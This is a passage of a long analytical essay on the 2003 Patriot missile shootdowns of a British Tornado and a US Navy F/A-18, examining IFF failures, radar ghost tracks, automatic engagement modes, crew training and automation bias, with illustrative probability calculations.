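To be 95 per cent sure, a crew needs odds of 19 to 1. Setting the expression equal to 19 gives:

*m* ÷ *f* = 19 × 41 ÷ 9 ≈ 87

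The test must therefore be about 87 times as likely to label a missile as a missile as it is to give a silent friend that label. Even if it caught every missile, it could mislabel only a little over 1 per cent of the silent friends. A test that labels 95 per cent of missiles correctly and 5 per cent of silent friends wrongly has a ratio of only 19, and about one in five of its missile labels would belong to friendly aircraft.

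The answer depends heavily on how often friendly transponders are silent:

| Friendly sorties without a reply | Silent friends | Ratio needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | About 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | About 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | About 870 |
| 1 in 10 | 4,100 | About 8,700 |

The lack of a reply alone would make a track more likely to be a missile than a friendly aircraft only if fewer than about one in 4,600 friendly sorties failed to reply. An identification mode that "performed very poorly" seems unlikely to have met that standard.

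The least realistic assumption is that ballistic missiles can stand in for anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado's label was "anti-radiation missile", and according to The Times, Iraq fired no such weapons at coalition ground systems. If it had fired one, the required ratio would have been 779 instead of 87. With none, every such label was wrong, so no test could have been good enough. Counting the nine ballistic missiles instead makes the crew's position look better than it was. Ballistic missiles are also easier to tell from a jet than some anti-radiation missiles are, because their arc looks very little like an approach to a runway.

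The calculation also counts each sortie and each missile once, but several batteries could detect the same silent jet and each could test it repeatedly, which gives a false label more chances to appear. The mix of traffic also varied by location, so a battery near a busy air base would encounter more returning friendly aircraft than the theatre average suggests. The flight-profile test also has to be separate from the IFF result, but Patriot had already used the missing reply to classify the track.

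Requiring 95 per cent certainty is also a choice. A crew who believed a missile was about to hit them might reasonably fire at much lower odds. An even chance of being right would require a ratio of only about 4.6, but half of the tracks they fired at would then be friendly aircraft. Commanders should decide beforehand whether to accept that, rather than leave the decision to a crew with a minute to spare.

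The coalition's planners could have done a rougher version of this calculation before the war. Nobody had the final totals on 22 March, but the planners knew they were sending up a very large number of aircraft, and exercises had already shown that Mode 4 often failed.

### A known weakness and an unchanged rule

This battery's required ratio was higher because it lacked Mode 1 codes and a data link. Suppose half of the 41 silent friends had faults only in Mode 4. A battery with Mode 1 codes could have recognised those, leaving about 20. Suppose also that a battalion with a good data link could have identified nine in ten of the rest as friendly. About two silent friends would remain, and the required ratio would fall from 87 to about 4.

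The fractions are again invented, but a missile symbol undoubtedly deserves more trust in a fully equipped battery than in one without codes or a link. With these numbers, the isolated battery's crew would need a test about 20 times as selective to be equally sure.

The people involved knew that the battery was short of equipment. Its crew had to work through a relay that the neighbouring battery provided and the battalion used. McCarthy described letting the battery operate without its data link as a conscious choice to protect the troops nearby, which is a reasonable inference from the British summary. FlightGlobal reported that the same battery had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before it shot down the Tornado, so the arrangement had lasted for at least a day.

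This differs from the American cruiser USS Gettysburg's attack on friendly jets in 2024. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. In Kuwait, it was clear which equipment was missing, but no known order made the crew's permission to fire depend on that equipment.

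The full rules of engagement remain classified and might have contained a restriction for isolated batteries. Any such restriction did not cover this shot, because both the British and the American inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules. A crew without Mode 1 codes, a data link or a direct line to its headquarters could therefore fire on a track that had not replied, after the same electronic check that had already failed to identify it.

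According to the U.S. Army's manual, Patriot units could expect much closer supervision, with tight central control whenever friendly air forces had air superiority, in order to prevent fratricide. Controllers would manage by exception, stepping in to stop prohibited engagements instead of directing every one. This works only if a controller can see what a battery is about to do and reach it in time. If a controller was delayed over the relay, the battery would probably launch.

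In a passage on fast-moving offensives, the same manual made preventing fratricide a primary consideration and called for clear, widely distributed rules for firing at enemy aircraft, but described the rules for enemy missiles as "less critical". This makes sense if the system can reliably tell missiles from aircraft, since there are few friendly missiles to hit by mistake. But Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, so the jet fell under the rules that the Army had considered less important for preventing fratricide.

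Commanders had a reason to let an isolated battery keep its right to defend itself. A crew without a data link may get no warning of a real attack and has nobody else to rely on. But the missing link also makes it harder for the crew to know whether they are under attack. A rule for such batteries would have had to weigh both dangers, and the public record contains no sign that anyone wrote one.

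## How a false missile track led to the loss of the F/A-18

The crew of the battery that shot down the F/A-18, unlike the crew of the one that shot down the Tornado, could see what neighbouring batteries were tracking and take orders directly from battalion headquarters. Partly because of these connections, two batteries and a command post wrongly believed on the night of 2 April that an Iraqi missile was approaching.

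### Missile symbols in Kuwait

In February 2003 the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screens of a Patriot command post in Kuwait. An employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers, from the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, told Riggs, who was there, that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery, which fired on White's F/A-18 within two months, was part of the same battalion.

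Some of the false missile symbols marked friendly aircraft, but more often nothing was there. The Army called these tracks "spurious", and the crews said they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them, which he said went to higher command. The battalion commander angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews had no way to practise telling them from real ones.

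A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion. Riggs quoted an internal Army briefing, mistakenly posted on the Fort Bliss website, as stating that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. According to the briefing, telling them could have minimised the problem.

Riggs put the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds. Iraq fired 17 missiles at Kuwait, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If there were only 200 false tracks and Patriot displayed every real missile, about one missile symbol in 13 was real. This figure is rough because several batteries may have displayed the same false track or the same missile. Still, a crew with no other information should have expected the next missile symbol to be false.

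Pilots had a different kind of warning. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which describes Patriot radars repeatedly locking on to allied aircraft. The pilots dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), turned hard and called the E-3 radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. A lock shows only that a radar is following an aircraft closely, so these pilots couldn't tell whether Patriot had labelled them as missiles. But the E-3 crews who took the calls knew there was a problem between Patriot and friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, wrote of "airborne highways" that would steer him clear of the Patriot batteries.

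### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

A Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar's dish. Nobody was hurt.

Some accounts date the F-16 incident to 25 March, but 24 March is better supported. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces (2003)*, a post that quoted a newspaper report from that week, and Trench Art both put it one day after the loss of the Tornado, which happened on 23 March. UPI also put the two events a day apart, but it gave 25 March for the F-16 because it dated the Tornado a day late, to 24 March. NBC News put the F-16 incident two days after 22 March, the Tornado's date in Greenwich time, which also gives 24 March. Of these accounts, only The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) arrives at 25 March without misdating the Tornado, because it puts the F-16 incident two days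 after 23 March.

Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover and left the system in automatic mode. UPI reported that they were sheltering from incoming artillery. If these reports are right, nobody was at the console to override a launch. No public account explains why the Patriot did not fire first.

The F-16 pilot seems to have mistaken a friendly radar signal for an attack and fired in self-defence, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado had. The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was a Patriot's. Another F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art, was less apologetic and said there was now one fewer radar to target them.

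### How two radars can produce a false missile

A radar measures an aircraft's distance by timing the echo of a pulse it sends out. If a second radar nearby sends out the same kind of pulse, that pulse can also bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly later. The first radar's computer may then process the late pulse as an echo of the first radar's own pulse from something further away.

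Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed this as the source of the false missiles. He is an MIT professor who had earlier exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 war. In his model, the false target, or ghost, appears beyond the aircraft by a distance of:

(*c* × Δ*t* + Δ*R*) ÷ 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is how much later the second radar sends its pulse, and Δ*R* is how much further that pulse travels. The formula divides by two because the computer calculates range as if the pulse had made a round trip. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

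The ghost lies in the same direction as the aircraft but further away, so it is higher. It can also appear to move much faster. In the table's invented example, a jet flies level and directly away from the radar, and its ghost is always 15 kilometres beyond it.

| | Jet | Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the start | 10 km | 23.4 km |
| Height 20 seconds later | 10 km | 20.6 km |
| Distance along the ground at the start | 5 km | 11.7 km |
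| Distance along the ground 20 seconds later | 10 km | 20.6 km |
| Average speed | 250 m/s | 467 m/s |
| Average rate of descent | 0 | 140 m/s |

The false track is supersonic, descending and more than twice as high as the jet, which is subsonic and flying level. Postol's own example produced a track resembling an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, two of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles.

This does not happen with every jet. With the same fixed delay, the ghost of a jet flying towards the radar would climb. Postol claimed only that ghosts can look like ballistic missiles at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars. The delay also has to stay fairly steady, or the false echoes would jump about and not form a track.

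### The evidence for interference

Postol called his explanation a guess, and no public document confirms his geometry. The official explanation is similar, though. Hawley attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. White's widow later sued Raytheon. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), the federal judge's ruling in that case, mentioned the Army's conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance.

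*Raytheon Says Army Aware of Patriot Missile's Flaws* (Kerber, 2007) reports that Raytheon pointed to the Army's new way of arranging its batteries, called "bounding over-watch", in which one unit stands ready to fire while another moves forward. In theory, this could have made their radars interfere with each other. Raytheon was defending itself in court and had good reason to blame the Army's tactics. Crews in Kuwait and Jordan had also seen false missiles before the advance began, so the new arrangement can at most have made an existing problem worse.

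John Pike, who runs the research site GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together and had not trained for it. That would explain why the soldiers had not seen these false tracks at home.

### When a second report adds little

According to The Washington Post, Central Command found that the reports from the two batteries and the command post made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same missile. The batteries' agreement was weak evidence of a real missile, because they used the same kind of radar, scanned the same sky, and could therefore make the same mistake. If Postol is right, each battery's radar pulses could also have caused the other's false tracks.

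As an invented example, suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 40 before any report. Each battery reports 95 per cent of real missiles and gives a false report 5 per cent of the time when there is none. One report multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. If the batteries' errors are independent, a second report multiplies them by 19 again. But if a false track on one screen has an 80 per cent chance of appearing on the other, the second report multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2.

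| Reports received | Chance that the missile is real |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One battery | 32% |
| Two batteries with independent errors | 90% |
| Two batteries that usually share their errors | 36% |

Because the batteries were prone to the same errors, the second report should have barely changed anyone's mind. Riggs's sources said the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, so the display encouraged the crews to treat each report as new evidence.

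Comparing the two tracks more closely might have been more useful. Two radars that detect a real missile should place it at the same point, while ghosts of the kind Postol described would usually appear at different points, because each lies along its own radar's line of sight. The distance between the two batteries' tracks is not public, nor is whether the battalion's computer had already merged them into one.

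### The night of 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, assured his crews that the Americans had changed their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". UPI quoted him after White's death. According to Hawley, the change was to keep the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target first.

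White was flying back to his carrier as wingman to his squadron commander. The Patriots below were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division near the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach on the road to Baghdad. Before the war, Riggs had sat in on intelligence briefings that predicted heavy chemical warhead attacks there.

One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, Echo Battery, which was closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Riggs's sources, the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. The sources thought the track looked more credible than any false track they had seen. The command post's screen also showed a second target, marked as unknown.

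The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired two PAC-3 missiles at the target.

White saw two white flashes through his night-vision goggles. He radioed that he had seen missiles launch, and he tried to evade them. UPI reported that he died six seconds after the call. The screens on the ground indicated that the missiles had destroyed their target, and the crews were euphoric.

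### Why standby failed as a safeguard

Making a launcher ready has very different results in semi-automatic and automatic mode. Nobody sees this while the launchers are on standby, because nothing launches in either mode. The new rule therefore hid the difference that mattered most to anyone about to make a launcher ready.

Hawley thinks the director only wanted the batteries prepared, and either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Central Command's account suggests a firmer intention to fire. According to its summary, as quoted by NBC News, the command post's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery "to launch status". The Washington Post described this as an order to launch two missiles.

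The order's wording doesn't show whether the director wanted to fire or only to prepare, because under the standby rule the director could have given the same order in either case. Hawley had seen the Army's investigation documents, which is a reason to take his version seriously, but he did not quote the director.

Central Command also found that the soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The summary gave no details, so outsiders don't know what the second look was supposed to involve. The best clue is in Stearns's ruling, which lists Raytheon's arguments about the Army's conduct. Many of them rest on an August 2003 letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region. According to Raytheon, the letter showed that the director had apparently not "amplified" the track before firing, although the air commander's special instructions required it. Amplifying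 a track means calling up its details, including its speed. The ruling does not mention what reading would have required the director to stop.

No court tested these arguments. Stearns dismissed the case because Raytheon could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

### Was the jet ever classified as a missile?

In Hawley's account, the crews fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and "found" the F/A-18, which happened to be where it was searching. This could have happened without Patriot ever classifying the jet as a missile.

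According to Central Command's summary, the first battery identified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, and the command post then mistook the jet's flight path for a missile's. However, a Pentagon official had told UPI that a ballistic warhead "looks entirely different than a fighter jet".

If Patriot had misclassified White's jet, better classification criteria or a recognised IFF reply might have prevented the launch. An IFF reply from the jet would have done little against a separate false track, because the crews were not aiming at the jet. To avoid hitting it, they would have needed to notice a friendly aircraft near the interceptors' path or recognise that the missile track was false.

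The number of tracks on the screens would help decide between the two accounts. There should have been two tracks, one for each aircraft, if Patriot took White's jet for a missile, and three if the missile was a separate false track. Riggs's sources mention two tracks at the command post, the missile and the unknown target. But CNA found that Patriot had tracked both jets and classified both as unknown, which would make the missile a third track. The battalion's data recorders should have saved the number of tracks, but according to Riggs they were not working.

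Raytheon also argued, again citing the Navy letter, that the command post's staff had failed to recognise that their target was taking evasive action. If they could have seen the target turning as White turned, the track must have been connected with his jet, because an unrelated false track would not have followed his turns. It could have been the jet's own track or a ghost made from echoes off it.

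Postol's mechanism could reconcile most of these accounts. MIT Technology Review described false targets that the system correlated with real aircraft nearby. If Patriot attached such false targets to the jet's existing track, its display could have changed the jet from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. That would fit both Hawley's statement that there was no missile and Central Command's that the batteries mistook the jet's track for one. This explanation seems the most likely, but it is an inference, and it fits CNA's finding only if Patriot had classified both jets as unknown before relabeling them as missiles.

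It would also help explain why the interceptors flew near the jet. A ghost lies beyond the aircraft on the same line from the radar, so missiles launched towards it from near the radar might well pass close to the aircraft. But Postol also saw a separate fault in the interceptor. He told MIT Technology Review that the missiles had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, when they should have searched only a limited area.

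### White's transponder

There is little evidence about the F/A-18's IFF. Citing the Navy letter, Raytheon said White "may not" have switched on his transponder. His father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told UPI that this would not explain much, because the squadron commander flying with his son would also have had IFF. The Navy also generally requires a Mode 4 check before an aircraft leaves the carrier.

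White's father is right that if Patriot classified both jets as unknown, one switch in one cockpit cannot explain it. In that case, either both transponders failed to reply or the fault lay on the ground. Patriot's own IFF equipment was vulnerable. UPI described an Army maintenance leaflet that warned crews about their habit of kicking it. The E-3 crew had correctly identified White's aircraft as friendly, but it is not public whether they did so from a transponder reply.

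### Signs of the error, and who could see them

| Sign | When | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false missile tracks | Weeks before | Patriot crews, battalion staff, Raytheon's representatives and readers of the daily reports |
| False tracks in Jordan | Before the invasion | The unit in Jordan and those it told |
| Two radars working close together, with units moving | Before launch | Battalion staff |
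| Both jets tracked as friendly | Before launch | The E-3's crew |
| An unknown target besides the missile | Before launch | The command post |
| The track's speed and other details | Before launch | The command post and the batteries, if they called them up |
| Two missiles rising from the ground | After launch | White, and anyone who heard his call |
| Evasive turns by the target | After launch | Possibly the command post |

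The track's speed was the easiest sign to check. Riggs wrote that pressing a tab would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. Checking might still have misled the crew, because if the computer was following a false target, the screen would have shown that target's speed, which could have matched a missile's.

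White's radio call was much stronger evidence. If a pilot sees missiles rising towards him just as a battery fires at a supposed ballistic missile, the launch was probably a mistake. But no public account mentions any way for the call to reach the command post in time. According to Government Executive, the Army's lessons-learned briefing recommended better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. The command post could have ordered the interceptors to self-destruct at any time before impact. The Army's board thought the director should have done so, and it recommended a reprimand for that reason.

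A third battery recognised the error that night. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, was tracking the jet of White's squadron commander when its symbol also changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The change was suspicious because an aircraft that has been flying for some time cannot become a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second jet got home.

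The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on their own, but they held fire because Echo's officers no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own after White's death.

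## What the crews could notice and do in the time they had

Alpha Battery's officers waited, checked the flight data and did not fire on the second Navy jet. The crew that shot down the Tornado eleven days earlier might have done the same with enough time, but the published sources disagree about how much it had.

### Ten seconds, one minute or three minutes

The Ministry of Defence estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley, in his 2007 report, put it at less than ten seconds. The Cove repeats the one-minute figure for the decision and gives three minutes for the time from the aircraft's classification to its destruction.

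Three minutes is probably too long, because the pilot had only just begun the descent that brought the jet within the missile criteria. One minute and three minutes could both be right if the crew's minute began well after the symbol appeared. The longer period would include a repeated IFF interrogation, which The Cove mentions, and the interceptor's flight, but the flight cannot account for much of it. If the jet was 16 miles away when the interceptor hit it, as The Times reported, an interceptor that took two minutes to get there would have averaged 480 mph, no faster than a jet.

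Hawley's figure is harder to interpret. He used it to illustrate how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles, although Patriot had labeled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile". He may have meant only the time between the failed interrogation and the launch. Or he may have applied a figure from another case to the Tornado. According to NBC News, for example, less than ten seconds passed between the flashes White saw and the destruction of his F/A-18.

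The minute may not have been a hard deadline either. At 16 miles, a subsonic ARMAT flying at 640 mph would have been 90 seconds from the battery, and a Kh-28 at 2,100 mph would have been 27 seconds away. If the track was moving at a jet's speed, the crew's missile hit it well over a minute before it could have reached the battery. A crew needs some of that margin for a second shot if the first misses, and the 16-mile figure may be wrong. Still, the Army had trained its crews to "engage early", and that doctrine may have shortened the time they took to decide as much as the supposed missile did.

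### What a crew could do

In his 2017 paper, Hawley described a Patriot engagement as a cycle in which people add outside information to the computer's classification, authorise or halt the shot, and can abort the interceptor in flight. They needed different knowledge for each of these actions.

| Action | What the crew needed to know | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Call up the track's details | Which speeds and heights rule out a missile | The Tornado met the missile criteria, and a false track may move like a missile |
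| Ask someone outside the van | Who was following friendly aircraft | The Tornado's attackers had only a relay through another battery |
| Wait | How long they could safely wait, and that the label might change | Training to react quickly |
| Withhold or block the launch | A reason to doubt the label and, in automatic mode, that a launch was coming | The F/A-18's tactical director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode |
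| Destroy the interceptor in flight | A sign of error that arrived within seconds | No known link between the pilot and the command post |

For the Tornado, calling up the details would probably have helped least, because the label was based on them. Outside information would have helped most but was slow to get. Waiting required no extra equipment, but it did require the crew to know that the computer might change the track's label, and the public record does not show whether anyone had taught them that.

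The crew that shot down the Tornado may also have had to act before a missile could launch. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) wrote in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study, that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the engagement, but they did not say which incidents. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, and so, reportedly, was the one that the F-16 attacked, which leaves the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's statement that the crew "launched the missile" fits this, although Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

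If the inference is right, the Tornado would have survived had the Patriot crew done nothing, because the system would have needed their consent to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, argues that automatic mode leaves the operator with only a veto. That describes the F/A-18 engagement well. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have had more control than that, but they still fired, and requiring consent protects an aircraft only if the operator has some reason to refuse.

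### The Patriot Vigilance project

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory carried out the Patriot Vigilance project for Michael Vane, the general at Fort Bliss. Vane had asked by email how to establish vigilance at the right moment, and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, the team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot units train and operate. The team briefed Vane in October.

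Vane wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to have the two nights reconstructed again. The project is therefore good evidence about the Army's habits and much weaker evidence about what any one soldier noticed. It also started from two failures. Trusting the symbol was the right response when the missile was real, and other American crews had correctly engaged nine ballistic missiles, presumably after much the same training. Hawley's report does not compare them with the crews who made mistakes.

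The team found a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system "without question". The Army had let crews go on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although tests had shown that it could. Instructors taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, as a routine to master. Units then graded crews on that routine, and good marks convinced crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

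The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in the batteries' vans and at battalion headquarters. According to Hawley, it had reduced its crews' experience and the amount of training they received after the 1991 war. Bode and Watts quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who describes the person who decided to fire on the Tornado as a 22-year-old second lieutenant "fresh out of training".

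More courses alone would not have solved this. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley distinguished training from expertise, which he defined as the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation using deep knowledge of the system and its tactics. Research suggested that operators needed several years of full-time work just to reach a journeyman's level. The Army's personnel system made it hard to keep them in one job that long.

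Crews had also practised for a narrow range of threats. Government Executive reported that, according to an Army lessons-learned briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. The Ministry of Defence said that the crew that shot down the Tornado was "fully trained", but that its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The crew may well have passed every drill without ever having to reject a missile symbol.

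### Over-reliance and inattention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, rather than errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

Vigilance loss is a decline in attention over a long watch in which little happens. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to monitor an automated system closely for long periods, and warns that a run of successes makes them less careful. Someone who has been out of the control loop also needs time to understand the situation before intervening.

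Much of the recent evidence comes from cars. Kahn and colleagues describe a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system that covered nearly 1,000 crashes. Regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers engaged enough. In the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts.

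Research on trust may be more relevant to Patriot. In one study that Kahn and colleagues cite, drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable. The Army may have done something similar by carrying its confidence from the Scud engagements of 1991 into the much busier skies of 2003. Kahn and colleagues also report that people with only a little experience of a technology can be overconfident in it, citing, among other work, a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn on national security decisions. That would fit a lieutenant straight out of training, though nobody has published a measurement of how much this crew trusted Patriot.

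Vigilance loss explains little about the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew were paying attention. They saw the symbol, interrogated the track, apparently more than once, and fired. Bode and Watts name a lack of vigilance from having too little to do as a key factor in both shootdowns, but Vane's complaint makes more sense as a criticism of operators for looking at the display without questioning it.

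Automation bias is a better explanation, but an imperfect one. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information that contradicted the label, so they relied on it partly because they had nothing else to go on. The crews in the F/A-18 case had been seeing false missiles for weeks, so they cannot have trusted every symbol without question. Riggs's sources thought the F/A-18's track looked more credible than the earlier ones, which suggests that the soldiers were judging tracks but had no reliable way to do it.

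### How the Navy ran a similar system

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same work as the Army's Patriot and has a similar range of manual and automatic settings, but Kahn and colleagues show that the two services have run them very differently.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | A preference for human decisions |
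| Identification | A small crew in a van, with a fully automatic setting available | Several qualified sailors can identify tracks by hand, even in an autonomous mode |
| Message in training | Trust the system | Parts of the system may fail |

A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF might be malfunctioning and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate an unidentified contact. But if there was too little time for that and no correct IFF reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A sailor following those instructions might have treated the silent Tornado as the Patriot crew did.

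Giving people the decision also does not guarantee that they will read the evidence correctly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

In December 2024, according to Task & Purpose, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning US Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The crew of the downed jet ejected. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that members of the watch team had not understood the plan for the aircraft's return. The shift was changing,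 IFF was malfunctioning and a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. Under these conditions, the cruiser's larger crew was not much better placed than the two people in a Patriot van.

Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire. The watch had received the kind of warning that White could not get to the Patriot command post, and had more time to respond to it, though an earlier order might still have come too late for the first jet.

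These cases do not show which service's approach is safer. Judging safety would require the number of friendly aircraft each system encountered and the number of real attacks each one stopped, and the published comparison includes neither number.

### Should the director have stopped the interceptors?

The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director based on evidence that it thought was available after the launch. Hawley considers this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more foreseeable than it was once its outcome is known. In his view, the soldiers did what the Army had trained and encouraged them to do.

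The board's position has some merit. The command post crew had an unknown target on their screen as well as the supposed missile, and could have called up the track's speed. Alpha Battery's officers, who presumably had similar training, stopped to examine the data. Hawley's own account also gives a reason to intervene. If the director wanted only to prepare the launchers, the launch was a surprise and a good reason to ask what had gone wrong.

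But there was very little time to ask. If the flashes White saw were the two launches, the interceptors were in the air for less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to recognise the mistake, decide it was serious enough to abandon the engagement, and give the order. Two batteries and the command post's staff agreed that a missile was coming, in an area where intelligence officers had predicted chemical attacks. If the missile had been real, destroying the interceptors would have left American soldiers unprotected. Alpha's officers, by contrast, were about 100 miles away and had not already fired.

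One way to test for hindsight bias is to ask whether the same evidence would have justified an abort if the missile had been real. The public evidence would not have justified one, so a reprimand for failing to abort looks harsh. The board may have had stronger evidence that remains classified.

It is fairer to criticize what soldiers did before the launch, because they violated existing launch procedures, and that criticism does not depend on hindsight. But Central Command did not identify those soldiers in its summary. Dennis White told The Washington Post that he did not hold the "young men" responsible for his son's death.

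Hawley places more of the responsibility on those who designed the system, wrote its procedures, trained its crews and commanded them in the years before the war. That is more persuasive than blaming one officer, although hindsight also makes it easier to argue that the shootdowns were almost inevitable.

### Whether a person could catch the computer's mistakes

The Army relied on its crews to notice when Patriot had misclassified something. A crew can improve on the computer only if it rejects false missile symbols more often than real ones. Let *v* be the share of false symbols it rejects and *w* the share of real ones. If 10 out of 100 missile symbols are real, the chance that a target the crew fires at is really a missile is:

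10(1 − *w*) ÷ [10(1 − *w*) + 90(1 − *v*)]

The numbers here are invented, but they show why telling a crew to be more sceptical is not enough.

| Crew | False targets fired at | Real missiles let through | Chance that a target fired at is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every symbol (*v* = *w* = 0) | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects half at random (*v* = *w* = 50%) | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Has useful outside information (*v* = 90%, *w* = 10%) | 9 | 1 | 50% |

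A crew can improve on the computer's judgement only if it has evidence that the computer has not already used. Trusting every symbol adds nothing to that judgement, and doubting symbols at random spares some friendly aircraft but lets real missiles through at the same rate.

Bode and Watts, who want a treaty on autonomous weapons, list three conditions for meaningful human control: people must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise a decision rather than just trust it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been told to trust a system whose weaknesses nobody had explained to them, had no wider picture of the airspace, and had perhaps a minute to decide, so they could not have reliably checked the system's label.

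Alpha's officers had better evidence than Echo's, because the change in the symbol gave them a specific reason to doubt it. The next day, Echo's officers had only a general distrust of Patriot, so they would probably have held fire on all fifteen missile symbols even if one had been real.

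## What Patriot had been tested for and why nothing marked the 2003 conditions as different

People in and around the Army had known for years about some of the weaknesses that nobody explained to the 2003 crews. Specialists had worried about Patriot's automatic mode since before the first battery entered service, and as recently as April 2002 Patriot had engaged friendly forces in a simulation.

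### From Safeguard to Patriot

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for the system's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they were adapted from the logic that controlled engagements in Safeguard. The United States ran Safeguard only briefly in the 1970s, so nobody had ever used that logic in combat.

Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computers ran most of the battle. Hardly anything friendly flies at the edge of space, and wasting an interceptor does very little harm compared with letting a nuclear warhead through.

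A simple formula shows how much these costs matter. Let *p* be the chance that a target is hostile, *M* the harm if a real attacker gets through and *F* the harm of shooting at something that is not an attacker. If interceptors always hit, holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing is the better choice when:

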